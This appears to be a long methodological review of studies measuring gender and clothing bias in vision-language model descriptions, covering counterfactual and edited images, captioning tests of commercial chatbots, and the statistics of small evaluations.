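A test with 20 job scenes can easily miss a stereotype that appears in one description out of a thousand. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used 171,000 generated images. "Counterfactual images" is the usual research term for matched photographs. The images came from an existing collection, generated automatically with Stable Diffusion using a technique that keeps the layout similar from one image to the next. One set might show twelve pastry chefs in nearly the same kitchen, one for each combination of two genders and six racial groups. Other sets varied body type, age and tattoos. Five open models wrote more than 57 million responses to these images, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a smaller number.

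Nobody could read all of that, so the researchers searched for words that a model used unusually often for one group:

s(word) = log₂ (rate of the word for this group / rate of the word for the other groups)

A score of 1 means the word was twice as common for the group. Howard and colleagues kept the words that scored at least 1 and had a GPT-4 model pick out any that might express a stereotype. For Black women the lists included "sassy", "bossy" and "curvy", and for Black men "rapper", "basketball" and "jail". Some models used words like "princess" and "goddess" for thin women. A tester who compared only women with men, ignoring race and body type, might have missed some of these.

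The lists show which words were more common for a group, but not how common they were. A word needed to occur only ten times in millions of responses to qualify. The lists are also incomplete. In a check on 300 words, people agreed with 82% of GPT-4's choices, but GPT-4 had found only 29% of the words that people considered stereotypical or offensive.

Gender mattered much less when the researchers asked for ratings instead of words. They told each model the person's job and asked it to rate things like competence and job performance from 1 to 10. Women and men of the same body type received similar scores, while obese people received lower ones. This doesn't contradict the result from PAIRS, because the models there had to guess the job, and a model that has been told a woman is a surgeon has no reason to guess that she is a nurse.

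Refusals can also distort the comparison. When Howard and colleagues asked GPT-4o for five keywords about a person, it refused for 5.9% of images of obese women and 4.0% of images of obese men. For the other body types and ages, it refused at most 1.5% of the time, though always slightly more often for women. If a tester drops only the refused images, the groups are no longer matched. It is better to drop both images in the pair and report the refusals separately.

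More images reduce the effect of chance, but they cannot correct a consistent bias in the image generator. If Stable Diffusion makes female mechanics look younger than male ones, generating more sets will not remove that difference. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the images may contain such biases. They also tested the models on 4,934 real photographs and found similar patterns in how often the responses were toxic. This suggests that the toxic responses did not occur only because the images were artificial. However, the real photographs were not matched, so they can't show that the gender differences have the same cause.

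Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the whole method. They argue that gender can't be switched while the rest of a person stays the same, because it has shaped the person's experiences and opportunities. Howard and colleagues agree about people but reply that they are changing images. This reply is fair for backgrounds, since a kitchen can stay the same whoever stands in it, but it works less well for hair, make-up and clothes. Observers use these to judge gender, so a tester has to decide which of them are part of the person's perceived gender and which are confounding features.

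### Real photographs with edited faces

A third approach starts from real photographs and changes only the face. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They used a Google image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, covering five racial groups and two genders. They instructed it to keep the clothes, body, pose, expression, age, lighting and background, and to change hair or accessories only where the new face would otherwise look wrong. The set, called FOCUS, contains 480 images.

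The researchers found that the edits changed the pictures, on average, about six times as much inside the face as outside it. GPT-4o recognised the intended gender in every image of the subset it checked. But about 12% of the faces had a different expression from most other versions of the same photograph, so a model that writes "smiling" for a woman may be right about her edited face even if the original man was not smiling.

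Chen and colleagues gave five models three kinds of task. In the first, a model saw two versions of a photograph and chose which person appeared to have a higher income, to have more education, or to be more comfortable to approach for directions. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and kept it only if the model chose the same person twice, which removed 19% of the comparisons. The models favoured men for income and women for being approachable. However, the researchers had asked them to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if the result reflected stereotypes. The answers therefore show that the models can reproduce stereotypes when asked to, but not that they would use them in a description.

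The multiple-choice task gave no such instruction. It showed one person at a time and asked for their salary bracket or level of education. All four models that gave usable answers placed men in higher salary brackets on average. On education, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 favoured women, while Qwen3-VL favoured men. The evidence for a salary gap is limited, because when the researchers allowed for the small number of source photographs, the confidence interval for the average gender gap excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question.

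In the last task, a model read a short biography, saw a portrait and recommended a salary. Gender had no statistically significant effect overall in any of the three models with published test results. For single occupations, 3 of 18 tests were significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance.

Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the multiple-choice questions about the edited photographs in FOCUS and about an existing set of ordinary photographs, then measured how far the answers for each gender departed from the answers for everyone. For salary, the departure in FOCUS was 56% as large as in the ordinary photographs for women and 41% as large for men. For education, it was 21% as large for women and 12% for men. These reductions are what one would expect if clothes and backgrounds had caused much of the original difference, though some of the reduction may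 be due to the two sets containing different people.

An edited face can clash with the body below it, for instance when a woman's face sits on a broad-shouldered man's body. To test whether this mattered, the researchers compared images where the new face matched the original person's gender with images where it did not. The salary gap was 0.112 on their scale in the matching images and 0.148 in the others. They take the gap in the matching images as a sign that clashing faces and bodies do not cause it. But in those images, the bodies and clothes also differ between men and women, which is the confounding that the editing was supposed to remove.

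The two figures are more useful together. If the face and the body (with its clothes) have separate effects that simply add up, then

face + body = 0.112

face − body = 0.148

which gives 0.130 for the face and −0.018 for the body. On that assumption, nearly all of the salary gap came from the face. The result may not carry over to other photographs, as both women and men often wear suits, scrubs and chef's jackets.

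The choice of image editor could also affect the results. Chen and colleagues made 120 more images with an OpenAI editor and compared the results across the six occupations. In three of six combinations of model and question, the gender gap was in the same direction with both editors for only half of the occupations, which is no better than chance. Each occupation had only two source photographs, so some of the disagreement could be random. Still, a tester who plans to report a gender gap for a particular occupation should confirm it with a second editor.

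The study did not collect open-ended descriptions from any model. Anyone could use its images to do so by asking a chatbot to describe each version and comparing the descriptions of the clothes, which should be the same.

### How strongly gendered the faces look

An editor can make a face look slightly feminine or extremely feminine, and both would count as "woman" in a test with two categories. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, studied whether the degree matters. They used 40 standardised portraits with neutral expressions, ten each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. A group of 415 people rated how female or male the faces looked on a scale from 1 to 7. Four models then wrote 50 short stories about each person's typical day.

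The researchers turned each story into a vector and measured how similar the vectors were. In all four models, stories about women resembled one another more than stories about men did. Stories also became more alike as the faces looked more typical of their gender. The topics did not differ consistently between stories about women and stories about men. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, wrote about basketball slightly more often for women.

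The faces belonged to different people, not edited versions of the same person, so something else about them could have contributed. Results for stories may also not hold for descriptions. Still, the result suggests asking a few people to rate how feminine or masculine each face looks before testing a chatbot, and reporting the ratings. If an image generator makes all its women look like fashion models and its men look ordinary, a test could find a larger difference than it would with ordinary-looking women. The study also shows that counting stereotyped words can miss a difference, since descriptions of women could be more repetitive without containing any particular word more often.

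### Whether to keep the clothes the same

Clothing is especially hard to control. If the woman and the man in each pair wear identical clothes, any difference in how a model describes the clothes must come from something else about the person. But some of the images will be unusual. Far fewer photographs show a man in a floral dress than a woman in one, and a model may describe the man badly because its training data included few similar pictures. If each person wears typical clothes instead, the pictures look natural, but the descriptions should differ because the clothes do, so the tester can't isolate the effect of gender.

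Researchers can avoid most of this problem by choosing clothes that both women and men often wear, such as scrubs, jeans, T-shirts, aprons and plain suits. Pairs of photographs with these clothes look ordinary but can still reveal stereotypes, because the model must choose between words like "doctor" and "nurse" or "shirt" and "blouse". Testing whether a model overlooks dresses on men still requires unusual images, and these should also show women in clothes that men usually wear, so that both genders appear in unusual images.

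When a photograph is unusual, the tester should check whether the model also gets unrelated details wrong. Suppose a model calls a man's dress a "costume". If it also miscounts the chairs behind him, and makes fewer such mistakes when a woman wears the same dress, the unusual image may be making its descriptions less accurate in general. If it describes everything else correctly, the word probably depends on his gender. The tester should also record which gender the model assigned to him, because if it mistook him for a woman, the test doesn't show how it describes a man in a dress.

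With enough matched images, a tester can vary gender and clothes separately. In this invented example, nobody is wearing a dress, and the table shows how often the model mentions one:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Long tunic | 12% | 3% |
| Jeans and T-shirt | 1% | 0% |

Each row shows the effect of gender for the same clothes, and each column shows the effect of clothes for the same gender. The table also helps explain a result from ordinary photographs. If 20% of the women and 2% of the men in a collection wear tunics and everyone else wears jeans, the model will invent dresses for 3.2% of women and 0.06% of men. If the men wore tunics as often as the women, the men's rate would be 0.6%. Matching the clothes therefore leaves about 2.6 points of the 3.1-point gap, and the remaining half point comes from women wearing tunics more often.

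### Choosing images for a particular test

A tester should compare results within each pair, whichever images they pick. Suppose a chatbot describes 200 matched pairs of people without necklaces. It invents a necklace for both people in 20 pairs, for neither in 170, for only the woman in 9 and for only the man in 1. The 190 pairs with the same result for both people provide no information about the effect of gender. In the other ten, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Several pairs made from one source photograph are not fully independent, so many photographs with one pair each are better than a few photographs with many pairs.

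Images that hide the person's gender altogether suit a separate test, of which gender a model assigns to a job. For comparing descriptions of women and men, these are the main choices:

| Images | What they can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | How large the difference is in the pictures people actually take | Whether it comes from gender, clothes or surroundings |
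| Ordinary photographs with blurred backgrounds or masked objects | Whether a result depends on the surroundings | Whether a change comes from lost evidence or from the picture looking odd |
| A small set of generated pairs, such as PAIRS | Whether a model chooses different jobs for women and men in nearly identical scenes | Rare stereotypes, or what happens with real photographs |
| Large generated sets, as Howard and colleagues used | Rare words, and stereotypes about particular groups of women or men | Whether the generator has added differences of its own |
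| Real photographs with edited faces, such as FOCUS | Whether the face alone changes what a model writes about the same clothes and scene | Differences in how a model describes hair, which the editor may change, or clothes that are not in the set |
| Standardised portraits with ratings, as Lee and colleagues used | Whether a difference grows as faces look more typically female or male | Anything about jobs or clothes in a full scene |
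| Matched people in both usual and unusual clothes | How much of a difference comes from gender and how much from clothes | How often such clothes appear in users' photographs |

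## Testing how clothing and gender are linked in descriptions

A model may rely on someone's clothes when it chooses between "man" and "woman", and it may also describe clothes and looks more for one gender than for the other. The first effect is easier to test, because the tester only has to record which gender word each description uses.

### A test of three chatbots

Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025), in *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, tested which gender words OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok use. They took 50 photographs from a public fashion collection, half from its "men" category and half from its "women" category. They asked GPT-4o and Grok, in Spanish, to describe "the person shown in the image". They opened a new chat for each photograph so that earlier answers could not affect later ones, and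 collected two captions per photograph from each chatbot, 300 in all.

Two annotators labelled everything by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They took each person's gender from the photograph's category and recorded whether the person's clothes, hair, shoes and accessories looked typical of women, of men or of neither. They also recorded which gender each caption stated, if any. In 43 photographs, the person's appearance was typical of their gender. In 4 it was typical of the other gender (one woman and three men), and in 3 it was typical of neither.

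The researchers then merged the two captions into one result per photograph, giving priority to a caption that stated a gender. The counts below follow from their percentages. Each cell gives the number of photographs with the right gender, the wrong gender and no gender:

| Photographs | GPT-4o | Copilot | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (43) | 41 / 0 / 2 | 21 / 1 / 21 | 41 / 0 / 2 |
| Unconventional (4) | 0 / 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 0 / 3 |
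| Neither (3) | 3 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| All (50) | 44 / 1 / 5 | 22 / 3 / 25 | 45 / 0 / 5 |

Overall, the stated gender matched the category in 88% of photographs for GPT-4o, 44% for Copilot and 90% for Grok. The captions were gender-neutral in 10% of photographs for GPT-4o and Grok and 50% for Copilot. Counted by photograph, the reveal rate (the share of descriptions that state a gender) was therefore 90% for GPT-4o and Grok and 50% for Copilot.

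### Seeing gender or stereotyping

Villalba-Osés and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Grok reinforce gender stereotypes more than Copilot does. They base this on a second analysis of the same captions, which counts a caption as "stereotypical" if it states the gender that the person's appearance suggests. In the 43 conventional photographs, that gender matches the one given by the collection, so every correct caption counts as stereotypical. GPT-4o and Grok score 95% for both accuracy and stereotyping.

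Current vision-language models recognise perceived gender almost perfectly, so a model that ignored the clothes and judged only by the face could get the same 95%.

The three photographs in which the clothes suggested neither gender don't help much in testing whether the chatbots link clothing with gender. Any stated gender counted as stereotypical for these photographs, and GPT-4o and Grok stated one every time. Both were right every time, perhaps because the faces made the gender clear.

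In the remaining four photographs, which show one woman and three men dressed unconventionally, GPT-4o described the woman as a man, Copilot described one of the men as a woman, and Grok made no errors. GPT-4o and Grok each left out gender for 3 of these 4 people, but for only 2 of the 43 who were dressed conventionally. If dress made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 400 tries. Something about these photographs probably made the chatbots avoid stating a gender, but it could have been a hidden face or an odd pose rather than the clothing.

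The researchers consider neutral captions desirable in a general-purpose chatbot. But a chatbot that writes "a man" for men in suits and "a person" for men in skirts still treats them differently because of their clothes, though both descriptions are true. A tester should therefore count errors and also compare how often the chatbot states gender for people in conventional and unconventional dress.

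Hair seems to have misled GPT-4o and Grok less than clothes did. Six of the women had hair that the annotators considered typical of men. Both chatbots called five of them women and described the sixth in gender-neutral terms. They also correctly identified the one man whose hair looked typical of women, whereas Copilot called him a woman. Seven photographs are too few to confirm the difference between hair and clothes.

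Readers may still infer a person's gender from a caption that contains no gender words. For *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), Wan, Lin and Kreiss asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had a given physical feature. Of the 316 descriptions, 53% were significantly more associated with one gender than with the others. The list covered bodies and faces more than clothing, but readers presumably also infer gender from "a person in a floral dress". To measure how neutral a chatbot's captions are when they contain no gender words, a tester could show them to readers without the photographs and ask the readers to guess each person's gender.

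### Prompts and labels

Copilot received a different prompt from the other two chatbots. When the researchers asked it to describe "the person", it consistently left gender out, so they asked it to describe "the man or woman" instead. Copilot still produced more neutral captions than the others, and it would have produced even more with the original prompt, so the different prompt does not explain its lower reveal rate.

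The chatbots' errors are not directly comparable because Copilot received a new, different prompt. That prompt was close to a forced choice, in which a model must answer "male" or "female". GPT-4o and Grok could write "a person" and still follow their prompt, and they might have made more errors with Copilot's. A better design would give both prompts to all three chatbots, and anyone who publishes a reveal rate should include the exact wording of the prompt.

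Grammatical gender makes Spanish captions harder to annotate. "Persona" is feminine, so "una persona sentada" (a seated person) can refer to a man. But if the caption continues with "está sentado" (is seated), the masculine ending reveals his gender without any word for "man". Annotators need a written rule for such cases, and the share of captions that reveal gender in Spanish may not carry over to English.

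The gender labels are also less reliable than they look, because the collection is meant for sorting fashion images. If someone had mistakenly put a conventionally dressed woman in the men's category, the test would treat her as a man in women's clothes, and would mark a chatbot that called her a woman as both wrong and stereotypical. One such mistake would hardly change the results for 50 photographs, but it would affect a quarter of the unconventional ones. To avoid this, people who cannot see the clothes could label perceived gender.

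### How many unconventional photographs a test needs

Grok's clean record on unconventional dress comes from four photographs. If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n photographs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A chatbot with a true error rate of 60% would have about a 2.6% chance (0.4⁴) of making no errors in four photographs. This is close to the 2.5% cutoff for the exact two-sided 95% interval, so Grok's result of no errors is compatible with any true error rate from 0 to about 60%. For GPT-4o and Copilot, which each made one error in four, the interval runs from under 1% to 81%. The intervals overlap so much that the test cannot rank the three chatbots. Grok also stated a gender for only one of the four people, so there is only one photograph from which to judge its accuracy when it states a gender.

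The textbook formula for the margin of error is misleading here:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With no errors, p is 0 and so is the margin, which wrongly implies that four photographs are enough to show the chatbot never makes a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this formula for small tests. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 test questions. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software includes, or a Bayesian interval, and consider the exact interval somewhat too wide. For no errors in four, the Wilson interval ends at 49%, so a chatbot that gets almost half of such people wrong could still have produced Grok's result.

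More photographs narrow the range quickly at first, then slowly. The table uses the exact interval and assumes that the model makes no errors at all:

| Unconventional photographs | Highest error rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 4 | 60% |
| 17 | 20% |
| 36 | 10% |
| 72 | 5% |
| 368 | 1% |

If a model makes no errors on about 70 photographs, a tester can conclude that its errors are uncommon. Comparing error rates between two kinds of clothing takes more photographs. Suppose a model gets gender wrong for 2% of people in conventional clothes and 10% of people in unconventional clothes. A tester needs about 160 photographs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

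The tester may also want to know whether the model makes more errors about men in women's clothes than about women in men's clothes. If the true error rates were 15% and 5%, the tester would again need about 160 photographs of each, or 320 unconventional photographs in total. Neutral descriptions don't count towards an error rate, so if the chatbot stated a gender only half of the time, the tester would need twice as many photographs.

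Only 8% of the photographs in the Spanish test were unconventional. At that rate, a random sample would need about 4,000 photographs to include 320 unconventional ones. Searching for such photographs deliberately or generating them is much more practical.

### Describing the same photograph more than once

Collecting more captions of the same few photographs is cheaper, but adds little. If a chatbot mistakes a man in a robe for a woman once, it will probably do so again. For n photographs with m captions each, the captions are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

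n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between captions of the same photograph. If r is 0.9, then 400 captions, 100 for each of four photographs, give as much information as 400/90.1, or about 4.4, independent captions. Bowyer and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which several test questions are about the same passage of text. They found that in small tests, even the usual correction for such groups gave unreliable intervals.

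Repeated captions still show how consistent a chatbot is. The published percentages imply that Copilot's two captions disagreed about gender, or about whether to state one, for 7 of the 50 photographs. Grok's disagreed for one, and GPT-4o's for either one or three, because two of the paper's tables conflict. Copilot apparently described one conventionally dressed man as a man in one caption and as a woman in the other, and the merging rule counted this as an error.

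That rule also makes the neutral share depend on how many captions the tester collects. If a chatbot leaves gender out of 70% of its captions for every photograph, 70% of photographs will be neutral after one caption, 49% after two and 17% after five. The effect was small for Copilot, with 50% of its photographs counted as neutral compared with about 56% of its 100 captions. It is better to report rates per caption and base the margin of error on the number of photographs.

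### Whether women's looks receive more mention

A test in the other direction starts with photographs of people whose gender and clothes are known, and counts what the model mentions. The best early example, which predates chatbots, is *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020), which used official portraits of members of the US Congress. The members all had the same job, wore business clothes and faced the camera, usually in front of a plain background. The researchers submitted the portraits to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for a picture, and sorted the labels into categories.

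After adjusting for age, race and party, the researchers found that women received an average of 5.3 labels about physical traits and the body, compared with 1.8 for men. Men received an average of 4.7 labels about occupations, compared with 3 for women. Men also received slightly more clothing labels than women. A tester who put clothes and looks into one category would have missed that the gender difference for clothing ran in the opposite direction from the one for looks.

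According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, the ten most frequent labels for men included "suit" and "necktie", while those for women included "outerwear" and "hairstyle". None of the women wore a necktie, so that difference was accurate. The difference between "suit" and "outerwear" is harder to judge. The women's jackets may have differed from the men's, or the service may have used a vaguer word when a woman wore the same kind of jacket.

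For hair, the researchers could check whether the photographs explained the difference in labels. The service gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and to very few men. By the researchers' count, 98% of the women and 90% of the men had visible hair, leaving out those who were bald or partly bald. Women were therefore about 1.1 times as likely to have hair to describe, which is far too small a difference to explain the gap in labels. This is selective mention, since the label would have been true of most of the men too.

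In a separate check on pictures that the politicians had posted on Twitter, paid workers generally agreed with the service's labels. Schwemmer and colleagues conclude that labels can be "correct and biased at the same time". Their standard for an unbiased system, conditional demographic parity, is easy to apply to clothes. For a suit, it requires

P("suit" | wearing a suit, woman) = P("suit" | wearing a suit, man)

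Some features are too vague to test this way. The service labelled more than 90% of the women as smiling and fewer than 25% of the men. One of the researchers counted smiles in 91% of the women's portraits and 86% of the men's, but found so many borderline expressions that the team advises against testing the word. In a clothing test, "elegant" and "stylish" would pose the same problem, unlike "necklace".

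The evidence is weaker for chatbots, which write sentences instead of lists. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs from Google Images, with equal numbers of women and men in each of seven occupations. They asked several models to describe each photograph in detail 16 times, then looked for words that were significantly more common in descriptions of one gender. The ten most distinctive words for women included "blouse" for GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The three models' lists for men all included "tie", "shirt" and "beard".

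Most of these differences could be accurate, because the photographs were not matched and nobody recorded what people were wearing. "Blazer" was distinctive of women and "suit" of men for both GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which could reflect different jackets or different words for similar ones. The result for "hair" is more suspicious, because the word was distinctive of women for GPT-4o and Gemini although most men have hair too. That resembles the result for politicians, but some of the men were probably bald or wearing helmets, and without a count of visible hair nobody can tell how much of the difference that explains.

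Selective mention should be easier to find in short descriptions, which have to leave things out, than in long ones, which may mention everybody's hair. GPT-4V averaged about 140 tokens per description and Gemini about 61. A tester could ask for one sentence about each photograph and then for a full paragraph, and compare how often the two versions mention a visible garment or feature.

This test would be much stronger with matched images. Howard and colleagues have published their models' responses to such images, including responses to a prompt that asks for a description. Anyone could check a sample of the images to see whether the image generator dressed women and men differently, then count the garment words in the descriptions.

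### The colour and style of clothes

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, generated 18,360 images of people in 102 occupations, varying race and gender. They made white, red and blue versions by changing the colour of the clothes and the overall tone of the picture. They then asked eight open models to "describe this person objectively".

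To score a description for competence, the researchers turned it into a vector and measured how far it pointed in the direction of words like "capable" and "skillful". All eight models used less competent-sounding language for blue images than for red ones, and seven also used less for blue images than for white ones. The differences were small. When all pairs of images were included, the gap between blue and red was between about 0.05 and 0.2 standard deviations, depending on the model.

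The gender scores raise doubts about the measure. Descriptions of women scored higher for competence in all eight models, significantly in seven. Yet the words most associated with women included "graceful", "elegant" and "beauty", while those for men included "distinguished" and "intellectual". Choi and colleagues say these words support the scores, but the words for men seem to suggest more competence. The measure may respond to flattering words in general.

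The result is mainly a reason to keep colours the same in a clothing test. The experiment cannot show whether the clothes or the tint of the whole picture caused the effect, and it did not test whether a colour such as pink changes the gender a model assigns.

Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, isolated clothes better by changing one feature of the same person at a time. They generated 500 faces and about 50 variations of each, including different hairstyles, make-up, glasses and styles of dress. Six open models then chose between pairs of words, such as "wealthy" or "poor", for each image. The measure of an effect was the change in how often a model chose the favourable word:

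shift = share of favourable choices after the change − share before

Style of dress caused the largest shifts of any feature, and worn or damaged clothing had a stronger effect than clothing meant to make a good impression. The models had to choose one of the two words, so the results do not show that they would call anyone poor in an ordinary description. Some of the shift may also come from the framing, because the clothing images showed the whole body while the original images showed only the head and shoulders.

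The same design could test how clothes affect the gender word a chatbot uses. A tester would generate images of the same person in a suit, a skirt, a dress and overalls, all at full length, and ask for a description of each. Kolli and colleagues removed combinations that they considered inconsistent, such as certain hairstyles on male faces. A clothing test would have to keep images like these, because they show whether a description reflects what is in the image or a stereotype about clothes.

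### Which chatbots the evidence covers

No published clothing test seems to cover the commercial chatbots current in late 2026. These are the commercial systems in the studies closest to the subject:

| Study | Commercial systems | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Schwemmer and colleagues | Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft Azure Computer Vision | Labels for clothes, looks and jobs |
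| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Words in descriptions of unmatched photographs |
| Villalba-Osés and colleagues | GPT-4o, Copilot, Grok | Gender words in descriptions of fashion photographs |

The paper on fashion photographs gives no version number for Copilot or Grok, so nobody can repeat the test on exactly the same models. The results for GPT-4o may not apply to its successors.

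A related paper, *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026), covers newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash), but it concerns which faces they associate with words like "attractive" and "criminal".

*Strike a POSE* (2026), an audit of image generators in which Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5.5 recorded what the pictures showed, comes closer to describing people. When the researchers asked Claude separately about gender, it never gave the opposite gender to the one requested from the generator. But in ordinary generated images, it answered "unclear" for 13% of the women and 1% of the men. In the Spanish test, Copilot also left out gender more often for women (64%) than for men (36%), though a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Neither result shows whether clothes were the cause. The audit's images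 all showed people at work, and uniforms or protective gear may have made some of the women harder to identify.

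## Testing which gender a chatbot assigns to a job when the photograph does not show it

A photograph of a firefighter in breathing gear or a cleaner seen from behind may show no sign of the person's gender. A chatbot can still describe the person accurately by writing "a firefighter" or "someone mopping a floor". If it writes "he" or "she", it has guessed, and the job is often the main clue in the picture. Testers can use pictures like these to find out which gender a model links with a job.

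Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji ran a test of this kind in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026). They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 60 pictures for each of 15 jobs, showing faceless or partly hidden people in settings that suited the job. One person checked every picture and threw out any with a visible sign of gender. The researchers then tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5.

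### An open request and a forced choice

The models answered two prompts about every picture. One was open-ended, "Describe what this person is doing". The other was a forced choice, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", with an instruction to answer in one word.

Three of the models almost never stated a gender when they described the pictures. The published percentages imply that they did so in one of 2,700 descriptions. LLaVA stated a gender in about a quarter of its descriptions, usually male. It described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men.

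Under the forced choice, all four models mostly answered "male". The table compares how often they did so with the share of women in each job, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Job | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL: "male" | Qwen2.5-VL: "male" | LLaVA: "male" | InternVL2.5: "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
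| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Delivery driver | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chef | 26% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Waiter | 70% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Librarian | 85% | 63% | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
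| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

Makeup artist was the only job for which all four models mostly answered "female". No model gave mostly "female" answers for any job that men mostly do.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the neutral descriptions hide biases that appear once a model has to choose a gender. LLaVA's results show that a forced choice can also change the gender a model assigns. In its open descriptions, LLaVA called 27% of the 60 hairdressers women and 8% men, but under the forced choice it called 97% of them male. It must therefore have answered "male" for at least 14 hairdressers it had described as women.

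The open prompt also encouraged neutral answers, because it asked about an activity and contained the words "this person". "Describe this photograph" is closer to what users ask for, and a tester should try both prompts.

It is harder to stay neutral in some languages. A Spanish description has to call a hairdresser either "un peluquero" or "una peluquera" unless it avoids the noun, so describing one is close to a forced choice. The researchers describe their own forced choice as a controlled probe, not something that happens in ordinary use, but a test in Spanish could show whether the same guesses appear in real descriptions.

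### Why the guesses do not follow base rates

Someone who defends guessing from base rates could accept "male" for a hidden firefighter, since about 95% of American firefighters are men. The same argument requires "female" for a hidden hairdresser. Suppose the hidden hairdressers had the same mix of genders as real ones in the United States. Qwen2-VL, which answered "male" for 88% of them, would be right this often:

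0.88 × 0.08 + 0.12 × 0.92 = 18%

Always answering "female" would be right 92% of the time. Over all 15 jobs, the same calculation gives Qwen2-VL an accuracy of about 57%, only slightly better than tossing a coin. A model that always chose the more common gender for each job would reach 85%.

The job still made some difference. Qwen2-VL answered "female" more often for jobs with more women, with a correlation of about 0.55 across the 15 jobs. The models may have a strong tendency to answer "male" that only the most strongly female jobs overcome. But this doesn't explain why Qwen2-VL called 37% of the pilots female, compared with 12% of the hairdressers, although only 7% of American pilots are women. Something in those pictures other than the job probably affected the answers.

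The researchers also asked Qwen2-VL to list the visual cues before guessing the person's gender. For a construction worker, it cited a high-visibility jacket and a drill and answered "male". For a florist, it listed a green shirt, a beige apron, brown boots and a crate of flowers. It wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women", then added that the job is "not gender-specific" and answered "male".

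Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising the stereotype and overriding it in favour of a male default. The example does show that the model can state the stereotype without following it. But nothing in the explanation supports the answer "male". If the job isn't gender-specific, the reasonable conclusion is that gender can't be determined from the picture. The explanation is also weak evidence of an override, because it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

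### Checking the pictures and the question

The models' answers reflect assumptions about jobs only if the pictures show nothing about gender. The image generator may have given some of the hidden figures broad shoulders, short hair or men's clothes, and "male" would then be a reasonable reading of the picture.

The generator doesn't seem to favour men in general. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used it to make 1,600 pictures from prompts that didn't mention a job, such as "a person, photorealistic", and software classified 93.7% of them as showing women. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, named jobs in the prompts but used other image generators, and found men in only 22.5% of the pictures for jobs that women mostly do.

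Checking the pictures by hand could have introduced a bias. If the generator at first drew most hairdressers as women, many of those pictures would have shown long hair or a narrow waist, and the annotator would have rejected them. A figure with short hair and a loose shirt would have been more likely to pass as neutral. The remaining figures could then look more masculine than those the generator usually draws. This is speculation, but a single annotator can't rule it out. In a check of 140 images by Contreras, a human and an AI judge disagreed mostly over unclear cases such as hidden faces, where the human inferred a gender more readily.

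The four models' answers are also suspiciously similar for some jobs. Each model answered "female" for just one of the 60 cleaners, and it may have been the same picture every time. The simplest check, which the study does not report, would be to cover the setting and ask a group of people the same forced-choice question. If they also called 90% of the hairdressers male, the models would be interpreting the figures the same way people do.

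The researchers repeated part of the test with real photographs, but only of construction workers and nurses, with ten pictures in each set. The nurse set also included doctors in scrubs. They report that the outputs closely matched those for the generated pictures. They also compared the internal gender scores for the real and generated pictures layer by layer. The correlation was 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses, and the nurse correlation was not statistically significant. The p-values fit a comparison of about seven layers, so the correlations show little more than that the scores follow similar curves across the layers. The researchers did not repeat the test with real photographs of hairdressers or babysitters, the jobs that had produced the most surprising answers.

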